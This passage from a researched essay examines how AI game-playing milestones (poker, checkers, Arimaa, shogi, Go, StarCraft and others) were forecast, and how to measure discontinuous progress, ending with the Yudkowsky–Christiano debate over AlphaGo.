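Solving part of a game separately can produce a strategy that loses badly. In rock-paper-scissors, if a solver assumes that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, every reply earns zero on average. The solver might then choose rock every time, and the opponent could win by switching to paper. Libratus mostly used a safer technique, which looks for a new strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent holds. Earlier versions of this technique had played worse in practice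 than the unsafe one, so Brown and Sandholm had to improve it before it was useful.

Each night, a supercomputer calculated replies to first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. The team added the finished replies in the morning.

Brown and Sandholm's tests against Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 champion program, suggest that real-time solving mattered most. The blueprint alone lost by 8 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a margin of error of 15. With real-time solving, Libratus won by 63, give or take 28. More computing alone had not been enough, although the blueprint was deliberately coarse in the last two rounds, where Libratus would not play from it. Tuomas Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the match also depended on the improved blueprint and the overnight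 repairs. The tests cannot settle this, because they did not measure the effect of the repairs.

Libratus seems closer to incremental progress than to a new method, though the step was unusually large. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown et al., 2018) later described repeated real-time solving as "the key breakthrough", but Claudico had already used a simpler form of it, and Libratus still relied on regret minimization and a smaller version of the game.

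DeepStack, from Bowling's group and colleagues in Prague, is more plausibly a new method. At each decision it looked a few actions ahead and used neural networks to estimate the value of what followed, rather than computing a complete strategy in advance. The networks' inputs included the probability of every hand each player might hold, because a poker position has no definite value without those probabilities. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program beat 33 professionals by 492 big blinds per 1,000 hands over 44,852 hands in late 2016. These players were not heads-up specialists, and only 11 finished the requested 3,000 hands, so the margin is not comparable with Libratus's.

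So the old approach and a newer one both beat professionals in a span of about two months. Six-player poker took until 2019, when Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals. Sandholm told Scientific American (*Humans Fold*) that Pluribus did this without graphics chips or extreme hardware.

### What people expected

Sandholm said that when he began working on poker, about 2005, he did not expect a computer to beat the best players in his lifetime. By the 2017 match he gave Libratus a 50–50 chance. Betting sites put the odds against it at between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1, which imply a 17 to 20 percent chance of winning (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). Les, who had played Claudico, said he did not know what to expect.

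The best forecast came soon after Claudico's defeat. In May 2015 Bowling, who had also given the shortest forecast for Go, said mastery of no-limit poker was one to three years away. Libratus won 20 months later. Les had been impressed by how much Claudico had improved on its predecessor in eight months, and Spice and Watts inferred from that pace that the program might need only another year.

The published margins make Sandholm's even odds look sensible. Claudico had lost to professionals by 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63. If such margins could be added together, Libratus would have matched the professionals provided Baby Tartanian8 was 29 better than Claudico. Poker margins add up only roughly, and all of these had large errors, but they gave no strong reason to make Libratus a 4-to-1 underdog. Bettors may not have known about the tests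 against Baby Tartanian8.

Even Libratus's builders did not expect to win by 147. "Nobody expected this, not even us," Noam Brown said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. One likely reason is that they had tested it against other programs, which mostly used ordinary bet sizes, so the tests showed little of what Libratus gained by handling unusual ones. Professionals had deliberately looked for weaknesses in how programs handled those bets. The swing from −92 to +147 may also overstate how much the program improved, because the human team had changed. Li and Polk, who had won the most against Claudico, did not play in 2017. Kim and Les did, and they had together lost about 10,000 chips to Claudico, though individual results depended heavily on luck.

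### When a diagnosis should change the forecast

Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster in 2015 gave Claudico's group a 60 percent chance of winning within two years if a repairable fault had caused the defeat, and a 10 percent chance if the whole approach was inadequate. With no information about the cause, the forecaster might consider the two explanations equally likely, for an overall chance of 35 percent. If the logs and Polk's comments raised the probability of a repairable fault to 80 percent, the chance of a win would rise to 50 percent. Two forecasters could therefore learn of the same defeat and reasonably disagree about what would happen next.

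The margin of the loss also matters, because a repair worth 100 big blinds per 1,000 hands is enough for a program that trails by 92 but not for one that trails by 500. Ganzfried gave examples of the rounding fault but didn't estimate how much of the loss it caused, so a forecaster in 2015 could not have known whether fixing it would be enough.

A diagnosis can also mislead, as Robert Hyatt's work on passed pawns did in chess. He described a real weakness, but programs did not have to overcome it to beat the champion. He also had no remedy for it, whereas Claudico's builders had a remedy for their program's weakness that already worked in the last betting round.

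## What do checkers, Arimaa, StarCraft and other games add?

Checkers, shogi (Japanese chess), several less famous games and the games that machines still lose let us check whether chess, Go and poker were typical. Like Claudico's builders, the team behind the checkers program Chinook explained in print why it had lost to human opposition, and two years later Chinook held the title.

### Checkers

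Arthur Samuel of IBM developed the best-known early checkers program in the 1950s and 1960s. Journalists wrongly reported that it had beaten a master and solved the game. Samuel had claimed neither, but most researchers concluded that checkers held nothing more of interest and turned to chess. Apart from a group at Duke University in the 1970s, hardly anyone tried to build a championship program until Jonathan Schaeffer's team began Chinook in 1989.

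So for much of the 43 years between Strachey's program and Chinook's title, no one made a serious attempt. A forecaster in 1989 who counted 38 years of failure and applied Laplace's rule would have estimated an 11 percent chance of success within five years. If only fifteen of those years had involved serious work, counting just those would have raised the estimate to 24 percent.

Marion Tinsley, Chinook's opponent, lost only seven games in 45 years, according to ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers*. Two of those losses came in his August 1992 match against Chinook, which he won by four games to two with 33 draws. Chinook scored 47 percent, which puts it only 18 Elo points behind Tinsley. This probably understates the gap, because draws are so common in top-level checkers. Still, if the two had been equally strong, Tinsley would have won at least four of the six decisive games about a third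 of the time.

In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues drew a stronger lesson from the defeat, writing that current brute-force techniques "alone will be insufficient" to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. They believed Chinook was close to the depth at which searching further would no longer be worthwhile, and they expected the same obstacle in chess. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) had predicted that Tinsley would "almost certainly" lose to Chinook eventually. Both predictions could be right, because Chinook's builders were writing only about brute-force search, not about whether the program would eventually win.

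In the rematch of August 1994, Tinsley drew six games and then resigned the title because of ill health. Chinook became champion without having won a game of the match. By then its builders had changed a great deal:

- A faster computer let it search at least two plies deeper.
- The team found that a single trick, giving up one piece to capture two, caused about half of the serious errors in its evaluations. They built a table of eight million patterns to detect it. With two smaller additions, this removed about three-quarters of such errors.
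- Its endgame databases, which store the exact result of every position they cover, grew from about 40 billion positions to 148 billion.
- Its library of opening moves became twelve times as large. Opening mistakes had cost it three of its four losses to Tinsley, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position.

The title therefore does not refute the builders' claim that deeper search alone would fall short. Like Claudico's builders, Chinook's found faults they could repair, and in 1994 and 1995 the program lost one of 196 games against strong opponents, down from seven of 99 in 1992. Their claim looks weaker if "brute force" includes the databases, which a computer fills by working through every position. In 2007 Schaeffer's team used search and databases of 39 trillion positions to prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

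### Backgammon and Othello

A machine sometimes wins before it is the better player. In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a short match. Berliner acknowledged that the dice had favoured his program and that Villa had played better.

Programs first approached the strength of the best players in the early 1990s, with Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon at IBM. It used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning, and trained the network by playing against itself. If the network gave one side a 60 percent chance before a move and 70 percent after the next, training raised the first estimate slightly. At the end of the game, the result replaced the later estimate. An early version, trained on 300,000 games, lost to leading players by 13 points over 51 games. A version trained on 1.5 million games lost by a single point over 40. Dating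 the milestone by Villa's defeat would put it more than a decade too early.

A match shows only that the machine had become good enough by the day it was played, and in Othello it had probably become good enough earlier. The champion Takeshi Murakami did not play the program Logistello until 1997, when he lost all six games. Hitoshi Matsubara (2015), in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How Will AI Change the World?"), calls this the tragedy of Othello, because the organizers had missed the moment when the two sides were evenly matched.

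### Arimaa

Arimaa gives forecasters a rare complete series of yearly failures at a goal that its sponsor announced in advance. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented the game in 2002, after Deep Blue's victory, to be easy for people and hard for computers. Syed (2015) recalls that in 2003 he offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020.

Arimaa players use a chess set and make up to four small steps in a turn, so a typical position has about 17,000 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. The board also changes slowly, which helps people plan ahead. In the first challenge, the best program played eight games against one person, under the terms in Arimaa's *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb*. Later programs had to beat each of three human defenders. The scores are on the Arimaa website.

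| Year | Human wins | Program wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8 | 0 |
| 2005 | 7 | 1 |
| 2006 | 8 | 1 |
| 2007 | 8 | 1 |
| 2008 | 9 | 0 |
| 2009 | 7 | 2 |
| 2010 | 6 | 3 |
| 2011 | 8 | 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | 3 |
| 2013 | 8 | 1 |
| 2014 | 7 | 2 |
| 2015 | 2 | 7 |

After eleven failures in the Arimaa Challenge, Laplace's rule gives an 8 percent chance of success in 2015 and a 29 percent chance of at least one success in the five challenges left before the deadline. But the eleven failures were not independent, because the same program, Bomb, lost the first five. Its developer, David Fotland, who also wrote Many Faces of Go, stopped working on it after 2005, and Fotland (2015) describes techniques that had been current ten years earlier. Bomb's defeats from 2006 to 2008 therefore added little to what the earlier ones had shown.

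Extrapolating the trend would have given a better forecast than Laplace's rule, provided the trend went back far enough. Programs won 7 percent of the games from 2004 to 2008 and 22 percent from 2009 to 2014. By the Elo formula, their rating deficit shrank from about 450 points to 220. At that pace, they would have caught up around the end of 2016. But results hardly improved within the later period, so someone who looked only at those six years would have seen a plateau. These estimates rest on fifteen program wins, against defenders who changed from year to year and may have been improving too.

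The winner was SHARP, a program by David Wu. In his undergraduate thesis on Arimaa, Wu (2011) noted that people had beaten the programs every year. Four years later his own program won "to everyone's surprise", as he wrote in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*. But Wu had evidence of its progress that did not appear in the public scores. In fast games against its own older versions, SHARP had gained at least 200 points before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one.

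If SHARP had also been 400 points stronger than the 2014 challenger against people, and the challenger's two wins in nine games reflected its true strength, SHARP would have had about a 58 percent chance of winning at least two of three games against every defender. But programs often gain less against people than against their own earlier versions. If only half of the 400 points had carried over, the chance would have been about 10 percent. SHARP also won 28 of 30 screening games against human players shortly before the challenge, which should have raised a forecaster's estimate. Wu thought SHARP had probably still needed some luck to win the challenge.

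Syed had hoped the prize would produce radically different methods. Others tried Monte Carlo tree search and a method based on patterns and plans, without much success, but SHARP used the same basic search as a chess program. Wu made it much more selective by writing code that picked out about 3 percent of the legal moves while keeping most of the important ones, and he tuned the evaluation function by hand. A forecaster who had decided that Arimaa needed a new method would have been wrong to dismiss the old one, whereas a forecaster of Go could go wrong by assuming that nobody would find a better method.

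### Shogi

Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which gives about 10^220 possible games, compared with 10^120 in chess. Programmers began working on shogi around 1975, a quarter of a century after they started on chess. Matsubara, a shogi programmer since 1977, attributes the delay partly to the game's difficulty and partly to the low standing of games research in Japan.

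The 1996 *Shogi Yearbook* asked professionals when a computer would beat one of them. Yoshiharu Habu, then the dominant player, answered 2015, and Kunio Yonenaga, a former champion, answered never. The Seattle Times' *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999) reported predictions ranging from ten years to never for the harder goal of beating Habu himself.

| Date | Human side | Program side | Result |
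|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Akira Watanabe, a leading titleholder | Bonanza | Human win |
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional | Akara 2010 | Program win |
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired | Bonkras | Program win |
| Spring 2013 | Five active professionals | Five programs | Programs 3–1, one draw |
| Spring 2014 | Five active professionals | Five programs | Programs 4–1 |
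| Spring 2015 | Five active professionals | Five programs | Humans 3–2 |
| May 2017 | Amahiko Sato, holder of the Meijin title | Ponanza | Program win |

So Yonenaga himself lost to a machine. The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013) reported that Shinichi Sato had become the first active professional to lose publicly to a computer, two years before the date Habu had given.

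Matsubara led the team behind Akara 2010, which chose its moves by a vote among four programs. Soon after its win, he predicted in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professional Players Versus Computer Shogi") that computers would be able to beat top professionals by 2015 at the latest. He had seen programs gain about one amateur rank every two years since the mid-1990s. In November 2015, he announced in *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaring the End of the Computer Shogi Project") that programs had caught up, meaning that they would probably win more than half of a long series against a top professional. No such match had taken place, so he relied on an analysis of playing strength. If the milestone is Ponanza's defeat of a reigning Meijin, which the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ) described as seeming to settle the contest, his forecast was two years early.

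An earlier target date had passed without a test. The International Computer Games Association's *Shogi Information* gave 2010 as the goal for beating a top player, at a time when the best programs were 700 or 800 rating points behind. Matsubara's colleagues had planned to play a top professional in 2010, but a likely sponsor withdrew and the 2008 financial crisis made it hard to find another, so the target was missed partly for lack of money.

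The 2015 score alone would also have been misleading. Programmers had to hand over their programs months in advance and could not change them afterwards, so the professionals could study them for weaknesses. One program lost by breaking the rules. In another game, the professional deliberately triggered a known bug in the program AWAKE that its author had not been allowed to fix, and the author resigned early in protest. Matsubara considered the event effectively a handicap match and thought that programs could already beat Habu in a series.

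Practitioners can also overstate their confidence in public. Before Akara played Shimizu, Matsubara told reporters that it had a 95 percent chance of winning. He later wrote that he had privately put the chance at about 75 percent, but felt that the person in charge ought to sound confident.

### StarCraft

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Programmers have held competitions between StarCraft bots since 2010, but for years strong human players easily beat the winners. In October 2017 the professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots, one of them from Facebook, in a total of under half an hour.

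In August 2017, DeepMind's published baseline agents for the sequel, StarCraft II, could not win a full game against even the easiest built-in opponent. Sixteen months later, its program AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each. The baselines were first tests of standard learning methods, so their failure was weak evidence of what a large team could do with more training and a system designed for the task. AlphaStar first learned from records of human games and then improved in a league of programs playing one another.

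Those ten wins came under favourable conditions. All the games used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not Wünsch's usual race. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. Komincz won a live game in January 2019 against a version that had to control the camera. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar, playing all three races with a camera view and a limit on its rate of actions, ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the official European server. This was a much stronger result, but it was not a match victory over the world champion. AlphaStar beat professionals under restrictions fourteen months after Song's win and reached the higher ranking two years after it. There is no date to record for an AI victory in a chess-style title match.

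### Failures that lasted

Some failures have lasted much longer, and others were continuing as of the last well-documented test. AI systems have improved so much since most of these tests that old scores cannot show what the best system of December 2026 could do.

Contract bridge has had a computer world championship since 1997. Partners first bid to decide how many tricks they must win, then play the cards without seeing each other's hands. In March 2022 NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, beat eight world champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals. But NooK and the champions played only as declarer, who controls both partners' cards after the bidding, and they always played the same contract against computer opponents. NooK had mastered a substantial part of the game, but not the bidding or the cooperation between partners.

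NetHack is a dungeon game in which one mistake can end hours of play. In 2015 a hand-written bot called BotHack finished an older version. In a large 2021 competition no entry finished the game, and hand-written bots easily outscored those based on neural networks. When researchers tested general language models on NetHack in November 2024, the best scored less than 2 percent on their scale of progress through the game. Whether machines had "solved" NetHack by then depends on the version and on whether a program written only for NetHack counts.

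The organizers of RoboCup, a robot football competition first held in 1997, aim for robots to beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. In June 2025, humanoid robots in Beijing played three-a-side matches without human control, and some fell over and were carried off on stretchers. Football robots have to see, balance and run as well as choose moves, so progress in board games is poor evidence about when they will succeed.

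General language models also played chess badly long after specialized programs had surpassed people. Around the beginning of 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1033 on a public leaderboard, well below an average tournament player. At that time, a prediction market gave a 44 percent chance that a language model would beat a leading grandmaster by the end of 2028. It is unclear how much these failures should count, because companies had little reason to train their models hard at chess. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a network of the same general type on positions scored by a chess engine, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead. Forecasters also have to specify whether a language model may write or run a chess program, since that would make it easy to beat a grandmaster.

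Video games show how quickly a record of failure by language models can become outdated. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red and then got stuck. In May, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, although it had more help from the software around it. Pokémon is heavily documented, so the model did not have to discover the rules. In July 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released a few small games without instructions. People could work them out for themselves, but the leading language models of the time scored close to zero.

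### What a list of milestones leaves out

A list of milestones reached leaves out the failures that haven't ended. Suppose programmers start work on 100 games in the same year, and each game has a 2 percent chance per year of being mastered by a machine. The average wait will be 50 years. After 30 years, machines will have mastered about 45 of the games, after an average wait of 14 years. A forecaster who studied only those 45 would conclude that long failures are rare, even though machines had failed at the other 55 for the whole 30 years.

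The remedy is to also count the years spent so far on games not yet mastered. In the example, programmers have spent about 640 game-years on the games they mastered and 1,640 on the others. Dividing 45 successes by the total of about 2,280 game-years gives the true annual chance of 2 percent.

The same calculation is possible for some real games, although the starting dates are debatable.

| Game | Count starts | Outcome | Years |
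|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | Title in 1994 | 43 |
| Chess | 1957 | Champion beaten in 1997 | 40 |
| Go | 1968 | Lee Sedol beaten in 2016 | 48 |
| Shogi | 1975 | Meijin beaten in 2017 | 42 |
| Arimaa | 2004 | Challenge won in 2015 | 11 |
| StarCraft | 2010 | Professionals beaten in 2018 | 8 |
| Bridge | 1997 | Full game not mastered by 2022 | at least 25 |
| Robot football | 1997 | Goal not reached by 2025 | at least 28 |

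The six finished games give six successes in 192 years, or 3.1 percent a year. Adding bridge and robot football, which are unfinished, lowers this to 2.4 percent. The drop is small because the table has only these two unfinished games, and nobody knows how many more belong there. Programmers drop hopeless projects without announcing it, and games that few people have tried to program rarely appear on lists. Both rates also depend on the unrealistic assumption that the chance of success is the same every year.

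Choosing the milestone after seeing the result also distorts the record. NooK's win counts as a victory at bridge only if playing the declarer's cards is enough, and AlphaStar's first wins count only if one map and one race are enough. Syed's prize avoided most of this problem because he stated the goal, the deadline and the type of computer before anyone knew whether a program would succeed. RoboCup's organizers also set their goal and deadline in advance, so their project will belong in the record even if the robots lose in 2050.

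## Did the milestones come from new methods or from steady improvement?

Deep Blue was a faster chess machine of a familiar kind, and chess programs improved smoothly, as one might expect. AlphaGo was a new kind of Go program, but whether it was a sudden leap depends on where the measurement starts. It was about four years ahead of the other programs of 2015, yet close to the level a forecaster would have expected from the previous thirty years of progress.

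### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new level − old level) / (earlier gain per year) − years elapsed.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100, so this one is moderate.

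Its researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production, and found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. They had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Jumps of over a century that also broke clearly with the past trend made up only 1.4 percent of new data points.

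The answer can depend on the growth curve one expects. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps that each equaled more than ten years of expected progress, if one expects linear or exponential growth. There were no such jumps relative to a fitted hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential curve.

New methods do not always produce jumps. AlexNet, the deep neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, improved on earlier results by less than ten years' worth of progress at the rate of the previous two years.

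Jumps can also happen without a new method. The Arimaa program SHARP used the same basic search as a chess program, but it gained about 400 points on its older versions in the year before its win. Arimaa programs had been closing the gap with the human defenders by about 42 points a year. If SHARP started level with the previous challenger and the whole gain carried over to games against people, it jumped more than eight years ahead of that trend. If only half carried over, it jumped nearly four years ahead.

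### Chess

David Levy could forecast the chess milestone from a curve because the curve was so regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the test to the top program at the end of each year on a Swedish rating list, whose testers play programs against each other on standard computers. It finds no jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and the one that stood out, in 2008, was worth four years.

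Four years of progress at the usual 50 points a year is about 200 points. The testers had moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reported that the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. That leaves perhaps 80 points for Rybka, or less than two years of ordinary progress. Ratings also jumped on other lists whose testers had kept their old computers, so some of the gain did come from Rybka.

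The Swedish list leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on custom hardware, but the ratings given earlier suggest that it was roughly on schedule when it beat Kasparov. The best machine gained about 47 points a year from Deep Thought to Deep Blue, compared with 50 a year from Belle to Deep Thought. An error of 100 points in Deep Blue's rating would shift the date the trend predicts for it by two years.

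### How much came from hardware?

Faster computers and better programs both raise a rating, and Grace tried to separate their effects. In chess, hardware seems to account for about half of the 50 points a year, although the estimates are very noisy. The clearest evidence that better programs account for the rest comes from running old and new programs on the same computer. On equivalent machines, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

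This casts some doubt on the close match between speed and strength in the 1970s and 1980s. Levy and Newborn found that from 1978 to 1989 each extra ply of search went with 200 more rating points, as much as experiments that varied only speed had suggested. If speed explained the whole gain, programmers would have contributed almost nothing in eleven years, which Grace considers implausible. Speed probably added less than 200 points per ply, and better software made up the difference.

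In Go, doubling the computing power of a Monte Carlo program raised its rating by around 100 points, enough to win about 65 percent of games against the same program at its old speed. Each further doubling added less. Grace judged this consistent with better hardware accounting for about half of the progress in Go too. Across the six fields in the report, including factoring large numbers and simulating physics, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

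A team's failures are evidence about its ideas but hardly about next year's chips, which the chip industry will deliver anyway. In 1993 Robert Hyatt put Kasparov 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. At about 25 points a year, hardware improvements alone would have closed that gap between 2001 and 2005. Hyatt's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was therefore pessimistic even on the assumption that chess programmers would have no more good ideas.

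### Was AlphaGo ahead of schedule?

Grace, writing two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The figure is rough. Few programs played in human tournaments, so the early ratings are programmers' recollections, and progress in the Ing Foundation's matches came in uneven steps. The best data are from Zen, whose rank on the KGS server rose by close to one a year.

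AlphaGo was about 4.4 stones stronger than Crazy Stone. It scored 77 percent after giving Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap, which computer-go.info values at three and a half stones because the player giving the handicap moves first afterwards. That score corresponds to a further lead of 210 Elo points, or about 0.9 stones at DeepMind's conversion of about 230 points per stone.

| Starting point | Gain | Years elapsed | Jump, at one stone a year |
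|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone in 2015 | 4.4 stones | under 1 | about 4 years |
| Programs of similar strength in March 2012 | 4.4 stones | 3.6 | about 1 year |
| Zen's win over Takemiya, to AlphaGo's over Lee Sedol | 3.5 stones | 4 | none |

The first two rows differ because the other programs had hardly improved since 2012. AlphaGo was four years of progress ahead of the programs of 2015, but this jump made up for the stall and returned progress to the trend line of the previous thirty years. Hiroshi Yamashita based his 2011 forecast on a trend line of this kind.

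The last row uses matches against people. Zen had needed a four-stone handicap and AlphaGo needed none, a gain of three and a half stones in four years, which is slightly below the usual pace. But a win shows only the winner's minimum strength, and AlphaGo may have been much stronger than it needed to be.

Such forecasts depend on the rank scale too. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom also put recent progress at about one rank a year, but concluded that Go programs might need about a decade to beat the world champion. One way to get a decade is to count each professional rank as a full year's progress. At a third of a stone per professional rank, three or four years would have been enough.

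Go programs moved well ahead of the trend only after they had passed the best humans. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself. Grace notes that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points, compared with roughly 200 a year for earlier Go programs.

A researcher Conn interviewed in January 2016 called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, and a bigger advance in machine learning than Deep Blue. That can be true even if the milestone arrived on schedule. Progress with the old method had stalled, and the new method returned the field to its earlier pace and then exceeded it.

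### Adjusting AlphaGo for effort

Before the match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, argued that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo's leap once they considered what had gone into it:

- **People.** DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people had written most of the leading Go programs.
- **Hardware.** The largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used.
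- **Data.** The team trained AlphaGo on a large collection of games from KGS. Brundage had not checked what data earlier programs had used.

He pointed out that AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2200 on its smallest hardware to well over 3000 on its largest. A gap of 800 points is worth about three and a half stones, or the difference between a good amateur and a professional. Comparing the largest version with Crazy Stone therefore mixed two contests, one for small teams with small computers and one for large teams with large computers.

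Other Go programs were also beginning to benefit from neural networks. Facebook's Darkforest, built by one or two people, had risen two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan on KGS. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, which reportedly used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan. If Zen was that strong, AlphaGo's lead over its nearest rival was smaller than in the published comparisons.

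Brundage was right about effort, but hardware cannot explain the whole lead. AlphaGo led by 4.4 stones on a single machine, before DeepMind spread it over hundreds of processors. A hundredfold increase in computing power is fewer than seven doublings, so even at 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have gained at most 660 points from it, or just under three stones. The real gain would have been smaller, because each doubling adds less than the one before and tree search is less efficient across separate machines. No one seems to have run this experiment, and a fair comparison would also have to include the computing power DeepMind used in training.

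Brundage added that the size of such a leap depends on when somebody makes the effort. The same algorithms would probably have been too slow to beat the best humans ten or twenty years earlier, while faster computers ten or twenty years later might have taken the algorithms from amateur to superhuman level in one step. If this is right, a long run of failures by small teams can be a reason to expect a bigger leap once a large team arrives, because the small teams have left so much hardware unused.

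Brundage later applied the same adjustment to one of his own forecasts, about programs that learn to play old Atari video games. Researchers score them on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the level of a professional games tester. Early in 2017 he extended the past trend and gave an 80 percent chance that the best median score would be between 300 and 500 percent by the end of the year. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) counts this forecast as correct because a system called Ape-X had reached 434 percent.

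But Ape-X used much more computing power than earlier systems. The best result with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223 percent, up from about 150, so roughly three-quarters of the year's gain came with extra resources. The forecast was right because researchers kept increasing the resources they used. Anyone who extends a performance curve assumes this will continue, usually without stating it.

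### Could forecasters have expected the effort?

The extra effort helps explain why the win came in 2015 and not several years later, but a forecaster could have used it only if there was some sign of it beforehand.

IBM had set a precedent in chess by hiring Deep Thought's builders and paying for Deep Blue, and Go was the most famous board game that computers had not yet mastered. But no one had made an effort of that size in Go in the 17 years from Deep Blue's win to 2014. Laplace's rule therefore gives a chance of about 5 percent per year that someone would begin one.

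The earlier calculation for May 2014 used roughly this figure for success with a new method. The figure may even have been too high, since a company that starts a project does not always succeed. A forecaster at the time had no reason to expect AlphaGo within seventeen months, but had good reason to allow for something like it within ten years.

By the end of 2014 the signs were much stronger. Researchers had published strong neural networks for Go, and Google owned DeepMind. The size of the project was still secret. Computer-go.info dates heavy corporate spending on Go from early 2016, "and probably earlier but privately". Forecasters could have known that a large effort was likely, but not that it was nearly finished.

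### Yudkowsky and Christiano on AlphaGo

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated whether very powerful AI would arrive abruptly or after years of weaker versions. AlphaGo became one of their main test cases.

Yudkowsky argues that ordinary parts can combine to produce an extraordinary result. AlphaGo contained few ideas that were new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. A system with 95 percent of the necessary technology need not have 95 percent of the ability. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions but keeps growing if the average is 1.001.

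Go provides some support for this. Chris Maddison and colleagues' December 2014 network lost most of its games to the program Pachi, so it failed as an attempt to build the strongest Go program. But most of what tree-search programs lacked was a network of that kind. A forecaster who looked only at its results against Pachi would have missed how close AlphaGo was.

Christiano expects smooth progress wherever many people are already trying hard to improve a measured result, because someone will usually take each available step as soon as it becomes worthwhile. Large leaps are then most likely in neglected fields, and he thought Go was one. The evidence for this predates the surprise in Go, so the label doesn't rest on hindsight alone. In 2013 Grace listed who was writing Go programs and found individuals, pairs and university groups. Chess, where programmers had competed seriously for decades,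 improved smoothly, as Christiano would predict.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether AlphaGo broke the trend. When DeepMind announced it, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of trend. But the decade in DeepMind's announcement came from experts' forecasts, and Christiano objected that one expert's bad forecast should not count for so much. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and that about one of those stones came from using more hardware during play. That gain is close to the normal pace for a period of nearly four years.

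Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that would make AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. Strong professionals are only a few handicap stones apart, so measuring progress in stones might understate a large improvement at the top. The rise from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed enormous to him. He also doubted that the earlier programs had deserved their 5-dan rank, and if they hadn't, the rise was even larger.

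Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the first point. But when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points for AlphaGo Zero, the result was closer to Yudkowsky's view. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, a lead of 11 years. Christiano subtracted some years for extra hardware and because games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences. His final guess was still about ten years, up from his first estimate of six.

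Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that computer chess had started improving slightly faster with Deep Blue and again when neural networks arrived. The rough ratings for Deep Blue do not support the first guess. The Swedish data used by AI Impacts are little help in testing the second, because they stop in 2018, when neural networks were only starting to change chess programs.

Weapons are the hardest cases for Christiano's view. AI Impacts estimates that the first intercontinental missile made about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate in how fast a military could send a payload across the Atlantic, and that nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. Governments had not neglected either problem. Christiano treated the atomic bomb as close to the most extreme case in history, and noted that it took years and tens of billions of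 dollars to develop. AI Impacts also found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak. Progress can be smooth in one measure and abrupt in another, so a forecaster has to use the measure that determines whether the milestone is reached.

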